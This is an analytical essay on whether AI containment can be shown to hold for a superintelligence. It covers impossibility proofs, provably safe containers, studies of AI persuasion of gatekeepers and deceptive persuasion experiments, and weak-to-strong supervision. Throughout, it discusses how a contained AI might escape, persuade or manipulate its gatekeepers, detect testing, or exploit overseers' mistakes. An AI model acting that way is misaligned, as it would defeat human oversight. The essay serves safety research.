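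An error of 0.1 in the slope would be hard to notice in the original range. Over 274 points, it changes the game rating by about 27 points, which would turn a 50% chance of winning into 46%. Fifty games between two models are too few to detect such a small difference, since the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Combining thousands of games across all the pairs helps a great deal, but it doesn't correct errors in the Arena ratings or reveal whether the line bends beyond the last model tested.

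Canale gives a reason to expect a bend, at least in a related quantity, the effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed level as models get larger. If the total effort is the sum of parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, even if it is too small to notice at first. Suppose one part equals 100 times the square root of a model's size, and another equals the size raised to the power 1.5. At size 1, the first part is 100 and the second is 1. At size 100, both are 1,000. At size 10,000, the first is 10,000 and the second is a million. Researchers who measured only small models would see effort growing slowly and badly underestimate what large models need.

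In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, Canale found hints of this pattern. The amount of training needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size overall, and the amount needed to correct risky stated preferences grew more slowly than size did. Both amounts grew faster among the larger models. Canale tested one training method for each risk and makes no claim about the most advanced systems. The study concerns training rather than containment, but the same reasoning would apply to a container with several weaknesses. If most escapes in today's tests come from a weakness that hardly gets worse as systems improve, the trend will be of little use for predicting a rarer weakness that gets worse quickly.

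Nobody knows what rating a superintelligence would have, either. Arena's ratings depend on voters being able to tell which of two answers is better. If both models' answers are beyond the voters' ability to judge, the models could get similar ratings even if one is far more capable. To use a curve of success against the capability gap, people would need a measure of ability that still works for a superintelligence.

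A large enough safety margin could make some of this uncertainty tolerable. An overseer needs an advantage of about 1,200 points in the game to win 99.9% of the time. If a slope error took away 200 of those points, its failure rate would rise from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 300. The highest of the four estimates at a gap of 400 is Debate's 51.7%, which corresponds to an advantage of only about 12 points.

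## The view that only proof could settle it

Measurements on today's models have to be extrapolated to a superintelligence, and the trend may change beyond the range researchers have measured. A mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness. Once someone has proved that the sum of two even numbers is always even, nobody needs to worry about numbers too large to test. Two groups of researchers have looked for this kind of certainty about containment. One offers a proof that containment is impossible in general, while the other wants to build containers that come with a proof that they hold.

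### The harming problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) introduced the impossibility argument, and a journal version with the same title (2021) made it widely known. The argument starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. Running the program doesn't settle it, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

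Alfonseca and colleagues define a similar task, the harming problem. A solution would be a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines in finite time, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Their ideal container would use this procedure to block R whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act.

To show that no such procedure exists, they suppose that somebody has one. They then take any program T with any input I, and build a new program with two steps:

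1. Run T on I.
2. If that ever finishes, do something that harms humans.

T runs in isolation, so the first step harms nobody. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when T halts. Anyone who gave the new program to Harm would learn whether T halts, and the same method would work for every other program and input. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do, so Harm can't exist.

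Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. Predicting its behaviour would then be as hard as predicting that of an arbitrary program. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can handle every case.

### What the theorem leaves open

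The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, set out the main objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers only need to know about the particular program they are working on. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also questions the added assumption that the AI runs arbitrary programs, since designers could build one that doesn't.

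Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty would be too general for such methods. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows that people can settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before halting. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 they noted that even among programs with only five internal states, about 40 remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

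A guard also has an option that the theorem leaves out, which is to refuse anything it can't verify. It could spend an hour looking for a proof that an action is harmless and keep the box shut if it finds none. The theorem implies only that such a guard will sometimes refuse something harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues say that some errors will remain even in the best case, but these could all be unnecessary refusals. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said in the Max Planck Society press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That is true of a guard that has to decide every case correctly, but not of one that may refuse. However, a guard that refuses everything is perfectly safe but worthless, and nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's useful work a guard could verify.

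Real computers also have finite memory, unlike Turing's imaginary machines. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will loop forever. In principle, then, someone could always find out whether it halts. This doesn't help in practice, because a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has many billions of bits.

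The theorem isn't specific to intelligence, either. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary laptop with enough memory, and people manage to contain laptops. It therefore can't explain why a superintelligence would be harder to contain than the systems in today's experiments. In the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues come close to conceding this. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones with good reason. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

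### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the requirements for AI containers with Babcock and Kramár, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that no method could fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and complains that people are working on the control problem without any proof that it has a solution.

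He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them |

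Further down the table, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people can trade control for safety but can't fully have both. He also offers a paradox against explicit control. An AI ordered to disobey can't obey without also disobeying, so no AI can follow every possible order.

This is a good argument against perfect obedience, but a container doesn't depend on obedience. Yampolskiy also takes a result from control theory that is more relevant to overseers. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence. That is a serious problem for an overseer who has to judge each plan the system proposes, but less of a problem for a wall, which only has to withstand what the system can physically do.

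Yampolskiy accepted the main objection to the scope of theorems like Alfonseca's before CSER made it. He says that in theory designers don't face an arbitrary AI, because they can build a particular one with safety in mind, but he doesn't expect them to. A leading machine learning conference drew some 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. Even if those 100 were ten times as productive as everyone else, he calculates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI.

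The headcount is a crude guide, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Still, an AI whose makers ignored safety is one particular program, so the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it. The AI would probably be very hard to verify, though, because nobody had designed it to be verified.

Yampolskiy thinks there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. No experiment could meet that standard of complete certainty, but nothing else people rely on could meet it either.

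### Containers that come with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. If someone proved that nothing a system did could open its container, the capability gap would stop mattering, as it does in the counting game once the first player knows the winning strategy.

Their plan relies on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula introduced in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, such as never contacting another machine. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

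The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy for this to work, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for a large body of mathematics takes about 300 lines of code. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the program or its proof.

In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example. Software extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen, which no number of test sums could have shown.

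It is doubtful that this would work for large models. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify directly, so they want AI to turn what the models have learned into ordinary code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that this code would perform as well as machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools.

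Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control such systems. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the starting assumptions. They infer that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI might find. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so a container without a known proof may still be sound. Its owners would have to rely on weaker evidence.

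*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible arrangement with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

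The verifier contains the AI by releasing only outputs that pass a mathematical check, so the AI itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give the same assurance, partly because a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested.

### The model and the thing itself

The main objection to both proposals is that a proof covers a description of the machine and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that certain internal errors wouldn't make its software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about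 a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

The same gap exists in a container's hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list limiting such modelling errors among the unsolved challenges. Dickson adds that even with a flawless proof about a machine, somebody has to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

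Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for doubt about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 1,000, this minimum probability is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

But ε has to be measured, which brings back the problem of generalising. A superintelligence might deliberately create the rare conditions in which the model is wrong. An error rate measured in ordinary operation could then be much too low, for the same reason that an escape rate measured on a weak system could be.

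Nora Ammann, a co-author, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says that the model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer backup system if they differ. She also points out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one states them openly. That is a real advantage, but the assumptions could still be false.

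People are harder to model than temperatures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. For the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game, the list would have to include opening the box, so the proof would fail. Designers could complete the proof only by taking away the gatekeeper's power to open the box, or by proving that nothing the AI typed could persuade the gatekeeper to open it. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer the first option. They expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and want secure hardware to enforce the rules instead.

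That leaves the people who read the system's answers and act on them. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could write a safe description of human psychology. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only where verification works. Mathematics is one task where it clearly does. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem-proving program and can only add to a library of proved facts.

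### Cheaper proofs

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. They hoped AI would take over much of it. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped so too, and noted that AI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one computer-checked library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. By 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had not managed to prove.

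This makes the labor required a much weaker objection to verifying a container's software. People have already verified a small operating system, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". If AI wrote the proofs, developers could plausibly verify much more of the software that isolates an AI system.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer the objection about models. Mathematicians completely define the objects in their theorems, whereas a physical object such as a chip can differ from its design. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

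*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their surroundings that people can analyse formally, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the models' errors. But Yu (2026) warns in the review *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

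Proof would therefore change the purpose of containment experiments without making them unnecessary. Researchers would test whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, rather than whether a particular AI escapes. Those results should carry over to a superintelligence better than an escape rate does, because the chip stays the same whatever system runs on it, but only if the tests had covered every condition that a superintelligence could create inside the machine.

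## Whether there is a limit to what persuasion can do

A proof about a chip doesn't cover the people who talk to the system running on it. If a far more capable system could talk even a determined person into anything, any container that a person can open would eventually fail, and good results with weaker systems would be misleading. If persuasive ability levels off as systems become more capable, those results could be a fair guide, because a system beyond that point would be little more persuasive than the ones researchers had already tested.

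*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses an analogy to support the view that a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than humans. Superhuman persuasion may be hard to imagine, but an intelligent adult can convince a child to act against the child's own interests. The analogy is weak in one respect, because even a much cleverer speaker may be unable to persuade a listener who has stopped weighing reasons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also cite influential theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits to how far people will change their minds.

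The two expectations predict different experimental results. If there is no limit, the success rate should keep rising as models improve, and people who hold out against one model should give in to a later one. If there is a limit, the success rate should level off, and some people should hold out against every model. The level also matters, because a limit reached only once 80% of gatekeepers gave in would be of little use for containment.

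A flat curve would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that listeners had reached their limit or only that speakers had stopped getting better.

### Models against human persuaders

Language models have been more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations, which implies that skilled humans had not reached any limit on how far listeners can be persuaded.

In an early comparison of human and AI persuaders, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 354 people as persuaders and 888 to take a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and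 human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The difference was small when the persuader was truthful (88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans) and larger when the persuader was deceptive (45.7% and 35.4%). The figures for deception overstate the persuaders' influence, because people who worked alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with those people, accuracy was 15 points lower among quiz takers Claude tried to mislead and 8 points lower among those a human tried to mislead. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it was deceptive.

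Those human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with much stronger human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. These persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

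The table shows how much people's agreement with a policy changed on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, beyond any change after a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

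Coaching may not have helped, since chance could explain the debaters' improvement. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. Human persuaders may well be close to the limit of their own ability, but listeners can be persuaded further, because the AI changed the views of similar listeners more. So a better persuader could probably win release in the AI-box games more often than human players did.

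The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and imposed a delay of about 90 seconds. An overseer could place the same restrictions on a contained system, which would reduce its usefulness far less than allowing only multiple-choice answers. But the result applies to the models in the experiment, and a more capable system might be more persuasive in 50 words.

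### Size, training and successive models

In the largest study of what makes models persuasive, published in *Science* later in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. This design let the researchers separate the effect of a model's size, measured by the computing used to train it, from the effects of later training and of the instructions it was given.

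| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size | 3.5 | About 8.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, developers' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| The best instructions instead of basic ones | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

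If persuasiveness depended only on model size, it would grow very slowly. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, doubling the 10.6-point effect would take between six and seven such increases, or nearly five million times as much computing. The trend showed no clear levelling off, though it must level off eventually because the scale ends at 100 points.

However, a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Among models that developers had already trained extensively in their own ways, a tenfold increase in size added only 0.3 points (95% interval: −1.2 to 1.9). A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o after the researchers trained it to persuade. A containment team that tests a model before such training could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive it would be afterward.

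Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. These figures describe the best persuader in one set of experiments. They don't establish a ceiling, because the next set could contain a better one.

Comparisons between generations of models are scarcer and messier. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But it included only five studies of GPT-3, four of GPT-4 and three of Claude 3, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

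In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 people in total, one in August 2025 and one that November with mostly newer models. In the first, a conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. They conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

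The raw figures for the two experiments aren't comparable, because in the second the models always argued against a participant's existing view. But Grok 4 was tested in both, so we can roughly compare the other models by their leads over it. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3 points in August, and its successor led by 6 in November. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trailed Grok 4 by 1 point in August, and GPT-5 led it by 4 in November. Both changes are consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment also differed in having models argue for both sides of the issue.

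*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
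|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three moved people further than standard GPT-4o had in either direction. Costello and colleagues describe the effects as broadly similar, and the results for the newer models come from a separate sample in a somewhat different experiment. Even so, the effects in the table don't appear to be levelling off.

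Together, these experiments make it unlikely that skilled humans or the 2024 models have already reached the limit of persuasion, but they are far from showing that there is no limit. An average change of 10 or 20 points leaves many people roughly where they started.

### Persuasion without a plan

Chalmers expected a superintelligence to win its release by working out its makers' psychology. At least one model has persuaded people while showing little sign that it could work out their psychology.

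In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The persuader wins by revealing the right two facts, but loses by revealing everything. In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the other it has to find out by asking.

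The first target was a simple program that changed its choice only when the facts it had learned favoured another proposal. When OpenAI's model o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it won 6% of games, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%. When o3 could see this information, it won 65% and the humans won 22%.

The next experiments used people as targets instead of the program. When the targets played someone with assigned preferences, o3 won 51% of games without seeing what they knew and valued, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When the targets followed their own preferences, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Chance could explain both differences, but o3 was clearly no longer failing as it had with the program. It asked few questions and gave people a lot of information.

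Other factors could explain o3's failure against the program, such as limited memory or the program giving it unusually little to work with. But if o3 did lack the ability to plan around a listener's mind, the measurements so far may leave out the ability that made Chalmers so pessimistic, and models' persuasiveness could rise faster once they have it.

It is unclear how much knowing more about the listener would add. When o3 could see the real preferences of its human targets, it won 94% of games, but there were only 18 games and the improvement depended on which games the researchers excluded. In the *Science* study, personal information about the listener added less than half a point. These results may not conflict, because a persuader can know some facts about a person without knowing what would change that person's mind.

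### How well people can resist

Gatekeepers know the system may be trying to get out, whereas most people in persuasion experiments don't know what the model is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how much a warning helps. Some of the 3,208 American participants read a short notice before talking with a model about politics. The notice said that language models can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. It cut the change in participants' views by 48%, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 60%.

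Blocking half of the persuasion is a large effect for a warning of a few sentences, but the other half still got through. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the model would take, and this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Knowing the AI's exact goal may therefore protect a gatekeeper less than one would hope.

Training may work about as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who completed a role-playing lesson on how language models learn had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would.

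Experience with a persuader also helps people resist it. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point of that lead with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker confidently saw through one of these attempts, agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues found no similar drop for human persuaders.

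A guard who has caught the system lying should be harder to persuade next time, which weakens the argument that risk builds up over many conversations. But Claude couldn't choose when to lie. It was randomly assigned to argue for a wrong answer about half the time, so its lies were repeatedly exposed. A system with aims of its own might lie rarely or not at all, and its guard would have little to learn from.

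Fact-checking is another possible defence. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive combinations made inaccurate claims about 30% of the time, against 16% on average, so a fact-checker would have many false claims to catch. But when Costello and colleagues looked only at the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by between 5 and 12 points, depending on the experiment. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims worked quite well, but such an instruction protects an overseer only if the contained system obeys it.

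People also differ in how easily they change their minds. Costello and colleagues estimated how much higher belief in a theory was after a model argued for it than after a model argued against it. The gap was 39 points among the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and still 17.5 points among the least easily persuaded. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, while frequent users of AI were persuaded less. Choosing gatekeepers carefully should help, but the experiments have not revealed a large group of people who can't be persuaded at all.

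### An opinion and a commitment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled AI-box trial with a language model as the AI and people as the gatekeepers; in the known AI-box games, people play both roles. The closest evidence is about opinions and quiz answers, and it is hard to use it to estimate how likely a gatekeeper would be to release an AI.

It is hard to tell from an average change in willingness how many gatekeepers would open the box, because opening it is all or nothing. Suppose a gatekeeper would have to move 45 points on some scale of willingness before opening it. If the average change were 14 points, there might be no releases if every gatekeeper moved by about 14, but quite a few if some moved by 50 and others hardly at all.

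In the conspiracy experiments, when GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and 7% of people moved by at least 40. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 18 points, and about 4% of people would move by 45 or more. If a better persuader doubled the average and the spread stayed the same, that proportion would rise to about 16%. So the share of gatekeepers who release an AI could rise steeply even if the average change in opinion grows modestly. The proportions for gatekeepers could be far lower, because these participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and a gatekeeper starts out sure.

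People may also agree with a claim without acting on it. Costello and colleagues asked participants in one experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they do in public than about what they come to believe in private, and a gatekeeper who has publicly promised to refuse has even more reason to be careful.

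Models can affect actions, though. In the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The donors gave their own money, but they had not resolved beforehand to keep it, and most people have no rule against giving to a children's charity. The people who gave way in Moore's role-playing game didn't have much to lose either. By their assigned preferences, they almost never ended up worse off than the program would have been in their place.

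A month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the *Science* study kept only 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. That might reassure someone worried about elections, but a gatekeeper needs to be persuaded only long enough to open the box. The most useful finding for containment may be that persuasion is often reversible. When a model corrected the false claims that participants had just heard, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. If the box opened only after a delay, someone else would have time to go through the system's arguments with the gatekeeper and correct any false claims.

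### A trial with real gatekeepers

To measure whether models can persuade people to break a commitment, researchers would first need people who have made one. They could recruit gatekeepers at random from the public and from people who guard things for a living, and pay each of them enough that losing it would hurt, say £500. The gatekeepers would promise publicly not to open the box. They would know that they were talking to an AI, that its goal was to be released, and that they would lose the money if they released it. Real bribes and threats would be banned, as in the AI-box experiment, and gatekeepers would have to confirm any release in a separate, deliberate step.

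The researchers would then randomly assign each gatekeeper to a human persuader, to one of several models of increasing ability, or to an AI that chatted about something else. The last group is necessary because some people will open the box out of boredom or curiosity. Every model would need the same instructions and the same extra training for persuasion, since the *Science* study found that both can matter more than model size. Some gatekeepers should serve for weeks, as real guards would. The researchers would report every game, including those in which the gatekeeper simply refused, and an independent reader could check the private conversations.

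The trial would need about 435 gatekeepers for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the release rate from 5% to 10%. That number is well within the range of studies like those on political persuasion, but the deposits would make the trial expensive.

The gatekeepers who refused to release the model would be the most informative. Researchers could test them again with a more capable model, and have a comparison group face the same model again to control for practice and fatigue. If persuasion has no limit, each better model should win over some of the people who resisted the last one, whereas a limit should leave a group who keep refusing however capable the models become.

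If gatekeepers stopped releasing the models more often, the models might have stopped getting better at persuasion. Researchers could check by training them further and measuring both how far they shift ordinary opinions and how often gatekeepers release them. If the models kept getting better at shifting opinions but were released no more often, that would be good evidence that the limit lay in the gatekeepers.

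## Whether findings from one generation of models hold for the next

Testing the same gatekeepers against a better model would show whether a finding about persuasion still holds. Researchers can test any safeguard in a similar way, by developing it on one generation of models and seeing whether it works on the next. The induction across generations requires the safeguard to keep working at every step. Some evidence comes from experiments in which weak models train stronger ones, and from what happened to real test environments in 2026 as the models inside them improved.

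### Weak models as teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people might supervise superhuman AI, before any existed, by putting a small model in the human's place. They first trained the small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

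They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

share recovered = (achieved − weak) / (strong − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels but reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels. The share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. A share of zero means the large model is no better than its supervisor.

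Burns and colleagues had reason to hope for a result above zero, because a model that can write complicated code probably already contains information about whether the code does what the user asked. Its teacher then only has to bring out that information.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used weaker models as teachers, training stronger "student" models on their labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing as the smallest. The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task.

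| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of the best added method | Share recovered as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Typically about half | Raised it to nearly 80% | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Improved it, especially for large students | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Added 10 to 20 points | Changes little |

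The task in the last row is closest to how developers align models in practice, because they use such predictions to decide which behaviour to reward. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

The trends also differ. Taken alone, the language results might suggest that a wider capability gap does no harm, while the chess results suggest that supervision would fail as the gap grew.

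The method added for chess was a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This is good evidence for taking small steps in chess, but in early trials the chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. On the language tasks, the method that worked was rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's.

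When students were much more capable than their teachers, they often improved at first, then got worse with further training as they learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the performance gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against excessive training and adds that the teacher needs to be accurate, with confidence that matches how often it is right.

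Recovering a large share of the gap doesn't mean a low failure rate, either. In the example above, recovering 80% of the gap would give an accuracy of 84%, and a safety filter that accurate would misjudge about one case in six.

### Why the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues list several differences between a small model teaching a large one and a human teaching a superhuman system. Because future models will learn from human writing, they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A superhuman model trained on human judgements might therefore learn to repeat human answers, including the mistakes, even when it could give correct ones. Today's large models have not had similar practice at imitating small ones. In the experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did.

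The large models had also read a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, which may have made it artificially easy to bring out human-level performance. A superhuman model will have no superhuman writing to learn from, so its best knowledge may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues made a small check of this with image models and found that a model that had learned from unlabeled pictures still did much better than the old, weak image classifier that taught it.

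Both of these differences would make the results too optimistic. Other differences could bias the results in either direction, since small models may make different kinds of mistakes from humans and nobody knows how developers will build superhuman systems. As a check, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar.

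The student models in these experiments had no incentive to exploit their teachers' mistakes, but a system trying to escape containment would look for its overseer's mistakes and use them.

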